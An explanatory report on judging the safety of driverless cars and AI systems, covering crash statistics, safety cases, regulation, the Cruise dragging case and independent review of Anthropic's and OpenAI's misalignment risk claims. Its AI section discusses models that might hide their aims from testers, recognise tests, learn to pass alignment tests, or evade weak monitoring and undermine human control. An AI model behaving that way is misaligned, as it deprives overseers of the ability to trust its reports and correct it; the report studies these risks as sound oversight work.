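Until then, Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its figures imply about 3 crashes of this kind, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 58. A fleet with so few serious crashes will probably have few deaths, though this is inferred rather than measured. Liu suggests the inference could fail because passengers may neglect their seat belts in a robotaxi, which would make crashes deadlier. In the IIHS sample, 5 of the 33 occupied cars had at least one unbelted person.

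Waymo has simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and because they recreate human crashes, they do not test for new kinds of mistake that only a driverless car would make.

### Failures without a crash

Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 such passes hits a child. A fleet that passed 500 buses would still have a 61% chance of hitting nobody, and its crash record would then show no sign that it had repeatedly broken a rule meant to protect children.

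Other failures cause harm that crash rates don't measure. During a power cut in San Francisco that same month, many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major intersections. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi, but an ambulance stuck behind one does not affect the rate. The company's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. This keeps the comparison fair, because police records omit untouched vehicles too, but it means neither side includes a driver who swerves around a badly placed car and hits a wall.

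Crash figures and observed behaviour conflicted most clearly on California's freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

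Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV was concerned that the cars kept entering places where people were working. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo had already tried to fix the problem, stopping freeway rides in May and recalling about 3,800 vehicles in June before resuming the rides in July. The absence of collisions in a few such incidents is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason as with the school buses. Further incidents after the recall are much stronger evidence that the fix had not worked. None of this contradicts the low injury rate on surface streets, where Waymo's cars continued to operate.

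Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, whatever the overall statistics. He concedes this may not be the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds, but thinks society will demand it. Individual incidents provide information that crash rates lack, particularly about failures a careful person would not make. But they can't show how often a fleet fails. A regulator who considered only incidents might ban cars that were preventing many more injuries than they caused.

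### Other fleets

Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated, and adds that even if true they would not apply to other companies. In the rule of three, F is the rate for one system in one set of conditions. Another company's cars have different sensors, software, remote staff and rules for releasing updates, so their F may be different, and nobody could estimate it by adding Waymo's miles to theirs.

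Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco during some of the same years as Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path, and the company later closed. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they did not have the mileage. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw conclusions.

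A new fleet therefore starts its own count from zero. Singapore's 30 approved self-driving vehicles covered about 189,300 kilometres (118,000 miles) without an injury in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads*. By the rule of three, this shows only that their injury crash rate is below about 25 per million miles, almost seven times the human benchmark in Waymo's cities. Drivers crashing at the benchmark rate would have had about a 64% chance of covering the same distance without an injury.

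## Safety cases and their outside review

A company with a new fleet has no crash record, so it needs another way to argue that its cars are safe before they carry passengers. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The method spread through industries where waiting to learn from accidents would be too dangerous. For example, after an explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case to a regulator for each installation.

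### The structure of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, which states a harm, a rate and a set of operating conditions. Its writers divide this claim into sub-claims that together should imply it, and keep dividing until each rests on evidence, such as a test result or a calculation. They also list their assumptions, for instance that somebody cleans the sensors every day.

Engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that would make a step in a safety case fail. A defeater may be a reason to think that a claim is false, to distrust the evidence for it, or to think that the top claim does not follow even if every sub-claim is true. For example, each part of a brake may pass its own test, but two of them may interfere with each other.

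Suppose a company claims that its car hits a pedestrian on no more than one in 10 million approaches to a crossing without traffic lights, at speeds up to 25 mph and in temperatures above freezing. A small part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A. Someone steps in front of the car on at most 1 approach in 100 | Driving records: video from the company's test drives | The test drives avoided busy districts |
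| B. The driving network recognises that person too late at most 1 time in 1,000 | Test results: 3,000 staged crossings with no late recognition | The tests used only adult-sized dummies |
| C. When the network is late, a separate emergency brake fails at most 1 time in 100 | Test results: 300 track trials with the network switched off and no collision. Explanation: a reading of the brake's code, which shows that the network cannot override it | Low sun blinds the sensors of both |
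| D. The car can stop within 20 metres of recognising a person | Calculation and brake tests | Worn tyres or ice |

Multiplying the rates in A, B and C gives 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 10 million.

The calculation behind D assumes the car is travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to slow. Slowing at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 12.5 metres, for a total of about 18 metres. On ice, where the car might slow at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 68 metres to stop, so the top claim excludes freezing weather. A reviewer could still object that ice lingers in the shade when the air is a degree or two above freezing.

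Another defeater is that someone could step out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead. At 25 mph the car could not stop in time, however quickly it recognised them. The company could respond by improving the car as well as the document, programming the car to slow to 17 mph wherever a parked vehicle hides the kerb, since it can stop within ten metres from that speed.

The multiplication is the weakest step. It requires the brake's failure rate in situations where the network has already failed, but the track trials measured it in ordinary conditions with the network switched off. If low sun always blinds both systems together, the brake adds nothing and the limit rises to one in 100,000. The combined confidence is also lower than 95%. By the rule of three, the trials for B and C each give a limit with 95% confidence. If the limit in A also has 95% confidence, the company can guarantee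 only 85% confidence that all three hold.

Explanation supplies none of the three rates, but it does support C, because the brake's code is simple enough for an engineer to read and check for every case. It can also supply defeaters. For example, if experiments showed that the network recognises pedestrians partly by the white stripes under their feet, B would be in doubt wherever the paint has worn away.

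Once the cars are in service, crash data can test the top claim, but at five such crossings per mile the company would need 30 million approaches, or 6 million miles, without hitting anyone. It can check the argument much sooner by counting late recognitions. Sub-claims A and B together imply at most ten in the first million approaches, or 200,000 miles. If the fleet recorded 30, at least one of the two sub-claims would almost certainly be false, even if the emergency brake had prevented every collision.

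UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. Koopman, the engineer who disputes Waymo's injury figures, led the original drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes for the safety case's writers to consider, and requires an independent assessment of the result. It also requires companies to define measurements that show whether each claim still holds in service, such as the number of late recognitions. It does not prescribe particular sensors or software. Because it concerns the quality of the argument and sets no maximum crash rate, two companies could both meet it with quite different crash rates.

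### Safety cases in law

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and dealing with hazards, and auditors must check it. The manufacturer must also test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulations are credible. After launch it must monitor the cars and report on their performance. The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver.

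The forum's rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this at the forum's March session, according to a report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a technology whose designers cannot list every situation in advance, but it relies heavily on whoever reads the safety case.

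The forum adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. The first, a UN Regulation, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The second, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, is a Global Technical Regulation that other countries can use as a basis for their own rules. These countries include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The American delegate said in January that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment.

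Countries that apply a UN Regulation normally accept one another's approvals, so one authority's review of a safety case can allow a system to be sold in many countries. At the January session, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for the competence of authorities would also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that only the authority granting the approval would have to meet them. The other authorities would therefore have no duty to employ people who could spot a weak argument that the first authority missed.

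UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the British government expected the UN Regulation to do so in early 2027. The later date is more plausible for the Regulation because countries usually have six months to object to a new one.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that would make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and improve road safety overall. On 17 June 2026, the government published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The transport secretary must have particular regard to the final principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and must assess each year how far the self-driving fleet's performance is consistent with them.

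A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than the average driver. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had also considered two other standards, a driver who never causes an accident and a fleet that is safer overall than the average human driver. The government's draft requires a level of safety equivalent to careful and competent driving, and no higher. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that a tester could measure, and that demanding more than the UN rules would delay the cars and their expected benefits. Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was unambitious for machines that do not get tired.

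Nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, so the draft describes how they behave. Its principles cover controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. Others are specific to self-driving vehicles, such as staying within the area and conditions for which the government has authorised them. An examiner can judge behaviour before a car has driven millions of miles. Judging behaviour also catches failures that do not show up in crash rates. For example, driving into a closed construction zone, as Waymo's cars did in California, is careless even if nobody gets hurt.

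The government also assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. The obvious objection is that human examiners developed their tests for people. A person who passes is unlikely to mistake a pedestrian for a stationary object, but a machine might drive well for an hour and still have a rare fault that no person has. The consultation acknowledges that self-driving vehicles may introduce different risks. The annual assessment could reveal such a fault, but only after the cars are on the road.

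Two U.S. bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the BUILD America 250 Act, contain safety-case provisions. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case. Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, this requirement alone would not make anyone outside the company responsible for approving the safety case.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

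In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that preparing the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. The people responsible missed it because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. They left unresolved about 40% of the hazards they had identified.

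In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they traditionally do when they analyse hazards. She also found little evidence on whether safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

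Readers often find it hard to correct the authors. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases had become too long and obscure for the people who needed them to use. A reader who finishes one sees the evidence the authors selected, and may have no way to learn about a test they left out. In the crossing example, the table would not show that the company had run 4,000 staged crossings and discarded 1,000 of them because of "sensor faults".

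One reply is to make the authors write the objections into the safety case. In eliminative argumentation, a method John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as the authors identify reasons to doubt it and rule them out. Any doubt they cannot rule out stays in the document. This makes known problems harder to ignore, but an author can still list easy objections and leave out the hard ones. Asking the system's operators for objections also helps. Uber's operators, for instance, could have told its engineers about people crossing mid-block.

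The other reply is independent review, since a reviewer with no stake in the result has less reason to look only for supporting evidence. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed BAE's work without checking it properly. Independence does little good if the reviewer lacks the time, knowledge or determination to test the argument.

### Anthropic's risk report

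AI developers have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section makes eight main claims, some with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm. The section also lists limitations, which serve as defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

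The strength of a safety case can depend heavily on how its sub-claims combine, as in the argument about hidden misalignment. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four sub-claims, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and tests of the finished models. In each, it calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support the stronger conclusion if they are largely independent. But if a model could hide its aims from testers, the reassuring experience with earlier models and the tests of the new ones might both be misleading for the same reason.

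A driverless car company can replace "unlikely" with a number by counting crashes or staged crossings. AI developers mostly cannot do this yet for misalignment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned in training to do well on them. Anthropic's numbered claims make it easier to see where a critic disagrees, but there is no agreed observation that would prove "somewhat unlikely" wrong.

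METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that, in their best judgment, the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of models to behave well.

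The reviewers were far more critical of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

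The reason for METR's agreement matters as much as the agreement, because an argument from limited capability weakens with every more capable model. A car that cannot exceed 5 mph is unlikely to kill a pedestrian even if its perception is poor, but that does not show the same car is safe at 40 mph. Anthropic has released new models since July. As the capability argument weakens, the company would need stronger evidence about alignment or safeguards, which Jurkovic and colleagues found lacking in the report.

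METR's review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, none of which altered its conclusions. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because a review that Anthropic had vetoed would not have been published.

METR's other reviews suggest that it does not simply endorse what Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI doing research and development was very low. METR had much more access for the August report, including to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*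 (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for early warning. In March, Anthropic revised a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed both versions and explained how its two reviews differed.

### What evaluators may see and publish

How much an outside reviewer can add depends on the terms of access, which developers and evaluators have argued over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried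 that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in a post called *An update on independent evaluators*. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, which is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. Only METR is at the third level, where its staff work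 inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

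The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, will test four claims that could appear in a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim depends on how faithful reasoning traces are. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms in detail, so readers can compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

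| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
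| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for findings, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

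The rule about staff conversations could considerably limit what Apollo reports. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot prove it from records, Apollo may report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also excludes information that documents tend to omit.

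*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, reports concerns from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, who can point out what an evaluator has missed, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of that promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

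Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four things the company thinks an evaluator needs: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR may well resemble a bank examiner in its expertise and access. But a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot choose someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, who depend on the companies' goodwill to be invited back. Vehicle approval has a milder version of this problem. A car manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, but that authority has legal powers that METR lacks.

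Redactions also make a review less useful to people who did not take part in it. In November METR published an analysis, based on internal data and interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion and its account of what is missing, but they have to trust METR on much of the evidence.

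## What the public and regulators are allowed to see

A system's transparency depends on who receives the information and what it is about. METR could read examples that Anthropic withheld from everyone else. Similarly, a passenger, a regulator and a crash investigator each see a different part of a driverless car operator's records.

### Grading transparency

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has tried to make transparency testable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of its transparency standard, which IEEE later ratified as IEEE 7001-2021 (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023). The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular person. The information must be honest, be relevant to the causes of what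 the system did, and come in a form that the person can understand.

The standard has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the feature that a level requires.

For accident investigators, each level builds on the one before. A robot reaches level 1 if it records its surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements. At level 3, the log follows a standard format and includes high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and at level 5 the designers also supply tools for viewing the log. The levels for users are independent, so a designer can offer an answer to "why did you just do that?" (level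 3) without an interactive guide (level 2).

Suppose a robotaxi runs on an end-to-end model. Under the draft's levels, an assessment might look like this:

| Group | What the operator provides | Level | What a higher level would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | A guide to how the car behaves, and a button that explains its last manoeuvre | 1 and 3 | Answers to "what would you do if...?" |
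| General public | Markings and a spoken message that identify the car as driverless | 1 | Information about its sensors and the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | A description of the system and how the company validated it | 2 | A simulation of the car |
| Accident investigators | Video, and a time-stamped log of sensor data, commands, steering and braking | 2 | A standard log that includes high-level decisions |
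| Lawyers and expert witnesses | A certificate for the company's quality management | 1 | An ethical risk assessment |

The operator could call this car compliant, but it could say the same of a car that reached level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a statement of compliance misleading on its own and want companies to publish the full assessment.

Uber's records from Tempe would have come close to level 4 for investigators, because they contained the labels and predicted paths that led the car to keep going. An end-to-end model has no such entries to log. Its operator could record a reasoning trace and claim level 4, but if the trace is unfaithful, investigators will have a record of reasons that did not cause the crash. Such a trace would fail the standard's own definition of transparency, yet an assessor who only checked that the log existed would not notice.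 The passengers' button could give unfaithful explanations in the same way. Winfield and colleagues report that the standard's drafters debated whether a system's interpretation of events might introduce errors that a plain log would not.

None of the levels in the draft sets a maximum crash rate. A car could get high marks for every group and still crash often, though investigators would find the causes more quickly.

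### Crash reports in the United States

IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the United States, the main legal duty to disclose comes from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, currently 106, and covers crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

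The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed these duties from 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) compares the two versions. For automated driving systems, the main changes were:

| Event | Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
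| Airbag deployment or a towed vehicle, with none of the above | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Any other crash | Report the following month | Report the following month, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| No crashes that month | Report that there were none | No report |

A robotaxi operator no longer has to report a crash in which another driver scrapes its stationary vehicle and causes $600 of damage, but it must report one in which the robotaxi scrapes a bollard, however cheap the repair. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than better driving. NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the companies' annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. It argues that it rarely followed up a report within a day, and that minor scrapes seldom reveal defects.

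NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but with gaps. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for outsiders, who need the first two to tell whether crashes increased after an update and whether the car was somewhere its designers never meant it to drive. The IIHS researchers needed the written accounts to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported.

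Companies also don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, which the IIHS complained about. When NHTSA sought to renew the order in 2026, it received fourteen comments, some of which asked for mileage, reports of near misses or independent verification. NHTSA rejected all three in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It considers the order a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and says it can demand mileage when it investigates. It also thinks verification would delay the first reports.

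This is a reasonable defence of the order as a tool for investigators. An agency investigating a possible dangerous fault in a car can start from a single crash and request more information. The public has no such power, so the reports give it a count of crashes without the mileage needed to work out a crash rate. The order does cover one kind of crash missing from Waymo's comparison with human drivers, in which the car touched nothing but may have contributed to someone else's collision.

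Crash-reporting rules do not require operators to report dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as blocking an ambulance. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about a clear pattern of interference with emergency services. The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes or blocking ambulances. A month earlier, it had withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme of safety evaluation and transparency for driverless fleets, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

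### Texas and the SELF DRIVE Act

States decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers on their roads, and some ask for little evidence. Since 28 May 2026, companies that operate driverless vehicles commercially in Texas have needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, as the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains. To get it, a company certifies its own vehicles in a written statement. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* lists what the statement must cover: the vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the driving system fails, they carry a recording device, they comply with federal law, and they are registered and insured. The list does not include crash rates, test results or a safety case.

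Companies must also give the state a plan for dealing with emergency services, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), and in June the department opened a public complaint process for serious safety concerns. Texas therefore learns what a company promises before its cars start operating, then relies heavily on recordings and complaints to find out whether the company kept its promises.

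The U.S. House's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would change what federal and state officials receive. Manufacturers would have to report their mileage every quarter for five years, which would fill the largest gap in the current data. They would also report crashes to a new national repository, which would make its data public, except for confidential business information. But they would have up to 30 days after a crash or 10 days after learning of it, whichever is later, instead of the current five days for serious crashes. Most of the minor crashes now included in monthly reports would no longer be reported.

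The bill would also bar states from requiring companies to report these crashes to them, except under a rule identical to the federal one. State agencies could use the federal repository, but they would have to follow federal confidentiality rules, and what they received would be exempt from release under the federal freedom of information law. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) notes that a single point of entry reduces the risk of company information leaking through requests for state records. Those requests are also one way for journalists and residents to learn about crashes on their streets.

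Manufacturers would have to show their safety case to the transport secretary on request, but would not have to publish it. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, opposes the bill because it would let driverless trucks onto public roads without independent safety verification, according to FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026). The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would require a crash report whenever there is a police report, including whether the car was outside its operating conditions, but would keep the same confidentiality rules. A House panel advanced the bill in February, but it was still pending when the House transport committee approved a separate bill on driverless trucks in May.

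### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered severe injuries.

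Cruise told the press that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, and did not mention the dragging. The next day, Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials, including NHTSA and California's DMV. The staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out what happened after the car first stopped. Cruise's crash report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

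The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise disputed the DMV's account, saying it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October.

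Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials began. Cruise's leaders had wanted to show officials the video rather than explain it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive them. Cruise paid for the inquiry, which is a reason for caution about that last finding, though the report as a whole was critical of the company.

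Cruise later faced three penalties for what it had told officials or failed to tell them. California's Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 payment, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

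A human driver caused the first collision and Cruise's software caused the dragging, but Cruise's incomplete account the next morning did a separate harm. Its other cars had the same software and kept driving for about three weeks, while officials lacked a fact they needed to decide whether that was acceptable. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. There is no sign that the delay led to a second dragging, but it exposed the public to a risk without regulators' informed consent. It also damaged Cruise's credibility, because officials who had once received a report with the worst part missing had good reason to doubt the company's other figures.

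Cruise's cars would have scored well on the IEEE scale for investigators, since the company had video and detailed logs, and its own staff soon knew what had happened. Its failure was in passing that information on. Because several agencies were asking questions, the omission had more than one chance of coming to light. If the SELF DRIVE Act had been in force, California could still have investigated, but its usual source of crash reports would have been a federal repository that relied on the company's own summary.

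### Remote staff

Crash reports also reveal little about the people who help driverless cars remotely. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of the staff who advise its cars work in the Philippines, but could not say how many. He stressed that they give the cars information and do not drive them. Senators were concerned about security, communication delays and whether people abroad knew American roads.

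Senator Edward Markey questioned Waymo and other companies in writing. Waymo answered that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Markey reported in March that the companies would not say how often their cars needed help.

How often cars need remote help matters more for safety than where the staff are located. One person can probably look after 43 cars if each needs help once a day, but not if each needs it every ten minutes, because a request would then arrive about every 14 seconds. A rise in requests could also be an early sign, before any crash, that an update or a new city was causing trouble. NHTSA has since opened a public docket for new guidance on driverless vehicles, including remote assistance, but guidance alone would not require anyone to publish how often cars need help.

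### The European Union's AI Act

European law gives some people a right to information about AI, but that right mostly does not cover cars. Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not to the people it makes decisions about.

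Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed uses such as hiring and credit. A rejected applicant could ask how a credit score affected the decision, but would have no right to the model's parameters or its overall error rate.

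Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date appears to stand, but it is unclear how the right it grants will work before the high-risk rules apply.

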